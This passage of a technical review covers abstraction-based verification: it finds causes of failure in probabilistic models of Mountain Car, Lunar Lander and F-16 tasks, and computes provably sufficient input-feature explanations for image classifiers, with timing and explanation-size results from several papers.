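In a version of the Mountain Car example, the car moves to state A or state B with probability 0.5 each. It then fails with probability 0.69 from A and 0.3 from B. The probability of failing by way of A is 0.5 · 0.69 = 0.345, which is higher than the 0.5 · 0.3 = 0.15 probability of failing without it, so A is a cause of failure.

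The first abstraction groups A with two later states, one of which leads to failure with probability only 0.2. The group therefore has a range of failure probabilities, and the program must use the lowest for the suspected cause and the highest for the alternative. This gives 0.5 · 0.2 = 0.1 for the suspected cause and 0.15 for the alternative, which is inconclusive. Splitting the group restores the value of 0.345 and confirms the cause. A single abstraction is enough here because it provides both a lower and an upper bound.

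However, the paper's equations for the solver don't match this example. They compute the probability of reaching A while failure is still possible, which is 0.5, instead of the probability of failing by way of A. A state that the car often reaches but rarely fails from could therefore pass the test.

The table compares a direct search of the full model with the version that splits the group whose failure probabilities have the widest range. It shows the smallest and largest model for each task.

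| Task | States | Full model | With abstraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | 203 | 1.41 s | 0.33 s |
| Mountain Car | 27,547 | 18.37 s | 1.22 s |
| Lunar Lander | 115 | 0.07 s | 0.08 s |
| Lunar Lander | 47,915 | 39.15 s | 9.92 s |
| F-16, reaching a speed | 84 | 1.47 s | 0.44 s |
| F-16, reaching a speed | 13,842 | 9,582 s | 396 s |
| F-16, reaching an altitude | 101 | 1.03 s | 1.35 s |
| F-16, reaching an altitude | 6,535 | 7,464 s | 320 s |

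This version was slower than the direct search on only four of the 39 models, each with fewer than 200 states. A second version, which splits the group with the most possible actions, was slower on six. On one of these, which had 5,670 states, it took 18.6 seconds instead of 6.6.

The number of states in a model is only a rough guide to how long a search will take. A direct search took 37 seconds on a Lunar Lander model with 14,200 states, but more than two and a half hours on the F-16 model with 13,842. Rafieioskouei and colleagues attribute the difference to the F-16 model's longer runs and fewer branches.

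They also generated the transition probabilities at random, because the simulators have no noise. The experiments therefore measure the search's speed, but the causes it found may not reflect real risks.

### Which input features are enough

To explain a network's answer, engineers look for input features instead of decisions. A set of features is a sufficient explanation if fixing them at their current values guarantees the same answer, even when all the other features change by up to some small amount. Fixing every pixel of an image is always sufficient but uninformative, so engineers look for a smaller set.

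The standard search starts with all features fixed and tries to free them one at a time. Each attempt requires a robustness check, so a 784-pixel MNIST image needs 784 checks. Bassan and colleagues run most of these checks on a smaller network, in which intervals replace neurons that barely change.

The smaller network gives a range for each class's score, and the full network's scores always lie within these ranges. So if the lowest score for the chosen class is at least as high as the highest score for every other class, the explanation is sufficient for both networks.

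The example has three inputs and two classes, and the network chooses class 2. Free inputs can take any value from 0 to 1. The example uses a simplified merging rule that is not sound in general, unlike the rule in the experiments.

| Network | Fixed inputs | Class 1 score | Class 2 score | Proof succeeds? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 2 and 3 | 15 to 22 | 46 to 55 | yes |
| Three neurons merged | 2 and 3 | 12 to 28 | 31 to 59 | yes |
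| Three neurons merged | 3 | 4 to 28 | 17 to 59 | no |
| Two neurons merged | 3 | 8 to 22 | 37 to 55 | yes |

The proof needs two fixed inputs when all three hidden neurons are merged, but only one after the program separates a neuron from the other two.

The full algorithm starts with 10% of the neurons. For each feature, it does the following:

1. Try to prove on the smaller network that the answer stays the same when this feature is also free. If the proof succeeds, free the feature.
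2. If it fails, run the counterexample on the full network. If the answer changes, the feature has to stay fixed.
3. If the counterexample is spurious, restore another 10% of the neurons and try again.

Restoring neurons makes the ranges narrower, so the program never has to fix a feature again after freeing it.

### Results for explanations

Bassan and colleagues compared this algorithm with the standard search on the full network, using CORA as the verifier for both. GTSRB contains photographs of traffic signs. The times are averages for the whole search, and the explanation sizes are the average number of fixed pixels when the search stopped at a time limit.

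| Images | Time, full network | Time, with abstraction | Limit for the size test | Size, full network | Size, with abstraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 208 s | 122 s | 100 s | 409 of 784 | 204 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,838 s | 1,181 s | 1,000 s | 449 of 1,024 | 308 |
| GTSRB | 23,504 s | 10,235 s | 10,000 s | 502 of 1,024 | 231 |

Abstraction cut the time by 36% to 56%. The smaller explanations result from the time limits, because both searches free features in the same order and would reach the same explanation if they could finish.

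The benefit of refinement depends on the network. On MNIST, a search that kept half the neurons throughout ended with 286 fixed pixels, compared with 204 for the search with refinement. On CIFAR-10, a search that kept 90% of the neurons throughout ended with 311, almost the same as the 308 with refinement. Most of the benefit on CIFAR-10 came from removing the first tenth of the neurons.

On the small safeNLP classifier, the time fell only from 0.71 to 0.66 seconds, which Bassan and colleagues attribute to the classifier's small number of nonlinear neurons.

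Anchors, a popular method that uses sampling instead of proofs, took less than 1.2 seconds per image on average. But its explanations were sufficient for only 25% of the MNIST images, 17% of the GTSRB images and 3% of the CIFAR-10 images.

The size of an explanation also depends on how much the free pixels can change. On MNIST, the average explanation had 59 fixed pixels when the free pixels could change by up to 0.007, and 219 when they could change by up to 0.012.

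### Minimal explanations and minimal abstractions

An explanation is minimal if freeing any of its features would break the guarantee, but the abstraction used to prove it need not be minimal. A larger network often allows a smaller explanation, as in the three-input example. Bassan and colleagues search only for a minimal explanation. They restore neurons in steps of 10%, so the final network may well be larger than the proof needs.

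As with abstractions, a minimal explanation may not be the smallest one, which *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (2026) calls "cardinally-minimal". The order in which a program frees features also affects an explanation's size, as it does for abstractions. In one MNIST test by Bassan and colleagues, explanations averaged 153 pixels when the program began with the pixels that affected the output least, and 231 when it went through the image in order.

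A non-minimal explanation can even be smaller than a minimal one. *FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) keeps the whole network and uses linear bounds to free many features at once. Checking each feature separately wouldn't justify this, because two features that can't change the answer alone may change it together. FAME instead adds up the most that each feature could contribute to a rival class's score, and frees a group only if the total is too small to change the answer.

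On a convolutional GTSRB network, FAME's explanations averaged 322 features and took 7.4 seconds. VeriX+, an earlier method that uses the exact verifier Marabou, averaged 338 features and took 185 seconds. VeriX+ is designed to find minimal explanations of the full network, while FAME's are minimal only with respect to its looser bounds. On a fully connected GTSRB network, FAME was again faster, but its explanations were larger, at 333 features compared with 313 for VeriX+.

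As in the search for a minimal abstraction, the program must keep a feature it might not need when a check is undecided. Undecided checks also limit the guarantee of Bassan and colleagues, because CORA can fail to reach an answer even on the full network.

De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban (2025) show how serious this problem can be in *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks*. They tested an MNIST network with about 230,000 ReLUs on three images, with a limit of 60 seconds per check. After almost four hours per image, the standard search still had 452 of 784 pixels fixed on average. It hadn't found a counterexample for any of them, so it hadn't shown that any were necessary.

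Their alternative lets undecided pixels vary in later checks instead of fixing them. More pixels can then change at once, which makes counterexamples easier to find. The method took 74 minutes per image, found counterexamples for 207 pixels on average and left 249 undecided.

De Palma and colleagues also reuse case splits from one check to the next and concentrate the search for counterexamples on the newly freed feature. These and other changes made the standard search up to 13 times faster on networks with 20 hidden neurons and up to 16 times faster on networks with 100, without removing any neurons. They didn't test the method against merged networks, so it isn't clear which approach saves more time or whether combining them would save even more.
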